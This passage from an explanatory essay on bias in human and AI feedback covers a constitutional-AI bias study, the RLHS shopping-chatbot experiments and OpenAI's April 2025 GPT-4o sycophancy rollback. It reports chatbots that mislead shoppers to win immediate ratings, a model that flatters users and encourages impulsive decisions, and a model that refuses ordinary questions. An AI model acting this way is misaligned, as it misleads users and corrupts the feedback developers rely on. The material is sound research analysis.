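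The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score than the other model in all nine social categories, and the difference was especially large for disability. The two models scored about the same on a knowledge test (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and on grade-school math (85.6 and 85.2 percent).

This is better evidence of reduced bias than a high agreement rate, because BBQ's answers don't depend on anyone's preferences, and a model that learns the annotators' stereotypes will do worse on it. It is also reasonable to credit the principles for the difference, since the training was matched.

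However, the researchers trained only one model on each set of principles, so they can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The nine results point the same way, but they all come from the same two models, so they aren't independent. BBQ also rewards a model for declining to answer, so a general habit of declining could explain part of the difference, but the evidence for such a habit is mixed. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On a survey of political opinions, however, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals. An agreement test would count this as a failure, even though the model was trained on principles from the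 public.

Human raters found the models about equally helpful and gave the model with Anthropic's principles a 22-point lead on harmlessness. That lead was barely significant and implies a win rate of 53 percent. The paper calls this measure harmlessness in its text but "harmfulness" in its table, and the table's label would reverse the result. The difference in stereotyping would not have shown up in the raters' choices or their overall scores.

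The study also doesn't compare AI labels with human ones, which is the comparison that matters most for AI feedback. Both models learned about harm from AI labels and about helpfulness from the same human labels, so the results can't show whether AI labels are less biased. Any preference for long answers in the helpfulness data would have affected both models, and BBQ wouldn't detect it.

### Ratings given after the consequences

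Some faults in a response don't show up until someone acts on it. A shopper might be delighted when a chatbot recommends an 8K television, then discover at home that the screen is only 4K. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is a prediction of how things will turn out, and that a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. They propose showing raters the consequences before they rate the response.

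In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then predicts the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the user wanted, and the rater judges the conversation with that information. The prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating. For this reason, even an imperfect prediction can help. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that predicted outcomes with the chatbot's own much smaller model, training still produced a chatbot that helped users on average.

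A score called true utility measured the benefit to users. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so someone who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one is $1,000 scores 0.67.

Training one small Llama chatbot on immediate ratings raised simulated users' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71. Training on ratings given after the outcome led to lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher true utility, at 0.18.

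Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another Llama chatbot on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
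|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an ordinary comparison of user satisfaction would have shown no difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that helped them. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant.

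The paper calls the first method RLHF, but a language model played the human raters during training in both conditions, so both chatbots learned from AI feedback. The same AI labeler rewarded misleading advice when it judged immediately and honest advice when it knew the outcome. Its bias came from missing information, so replacing people with a model did not remove it.

The gains also appeared on tests with independent answers. On one set of questions designed to detect invented facts, accuracy was 57 percent before this training, 50 percent after training on immediate ratings and 58 percent after training on delayed ones.

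The shopping task made outcomes unusually easy to judge. The researchers knew the facts because they had written the product descriptions, and participants weren't spending their own money. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would have little reason to mark down a chatbot that wrongly discouraged a good purchase. Their true utility would be 0, still higher than the −0.16 for users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

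It is also hard to know how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, total utility can be at most 10. Ignoring everything after step 10 could put the estimated difference between two chatbots off by up to 3.1, while waiting until step 50 cuts this maximum error to about 0.05. A rater can learn within minutes whether a television is 8K, but the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear.

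### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Immediate approval can mislead a developer, as it did with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

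OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills and behavior | Generally good | No test used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | It measured ratings, side-by-side choices and usage |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |

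OpenAI had to choose between the users' favorable response and the testers' vague doubts. It sided with the users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The update had also added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' immediate approval was therefore part of both the training signal and the evidence for releasing the model. This is the circularity problem in a deployed product, although the labels came from users instead of paid annotators.

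The evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence about what the checks missed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message (the standing instructions) that had "unintended behavior effects". Some of the sycophancy may therefore have come from the instructions rather than from training.

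User feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored usage and users' reactions in the two days after the full release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. People can give a single flattering reply a thumbs-up and still object once they notice a pattern. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

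OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and try an early trial phase with volunteers. It committed to blocking a release over problems with traits such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. This last change matters most for circularity, because it lets OpenAI use a written standard and expert judgement to overrule a favorable user response. It also gives OpenAI's staff more power to decide what counts as good behavior.

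Sycophancy was still a concern in 2026. In October, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, described OpenAI's growing efforts to make ChatGPT disagree with users when there is good reason to. Vladimir Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reported on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses in language models change over time. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. A trend across many models can't show how much of the increase in sycophancy comes from the labels, because developers have also changed many other parts of training.

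### Costs, confounds and the choice of outcome

Outcome tests are expensive. Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine reward models because of the cost, and even with 12,190 votes they couldn't reliably distinguish policies with neighboring scores. Rare harms are even harder to measure. Suppose one model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 1,000 and another does so in two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to check about 23,500 conversations with each model, even if every harmful conversation were obvious.

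Results also depend on other parts of training, such as the starting model, the prompts and when training stops. Huang and colleagues' matched design offers a way to control for these factors. Researchers could train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, give annotators and the AI labeler the same instructions, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They could then test both policies for stereotypes, factual errors and sycophancy, and follow up with users after they had acted on the policies' advice. If the policy trained on AI labels consistently did better on one of these measures, that would be good evidence that the AI labels had less of the corresponding bias, or at least passed less of it on.

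Someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. This was easy for televisions because each participant had a stated requirement, but even there Liang and colleagues had to decide that overpaying was better than buying nothing. The decision is harder under OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A lonely user might remain satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees, while losing touch with friends who don't. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period won't settle whether that is a good outcome, because the answer depends on how much weight the developer gives to the user's own judgment.
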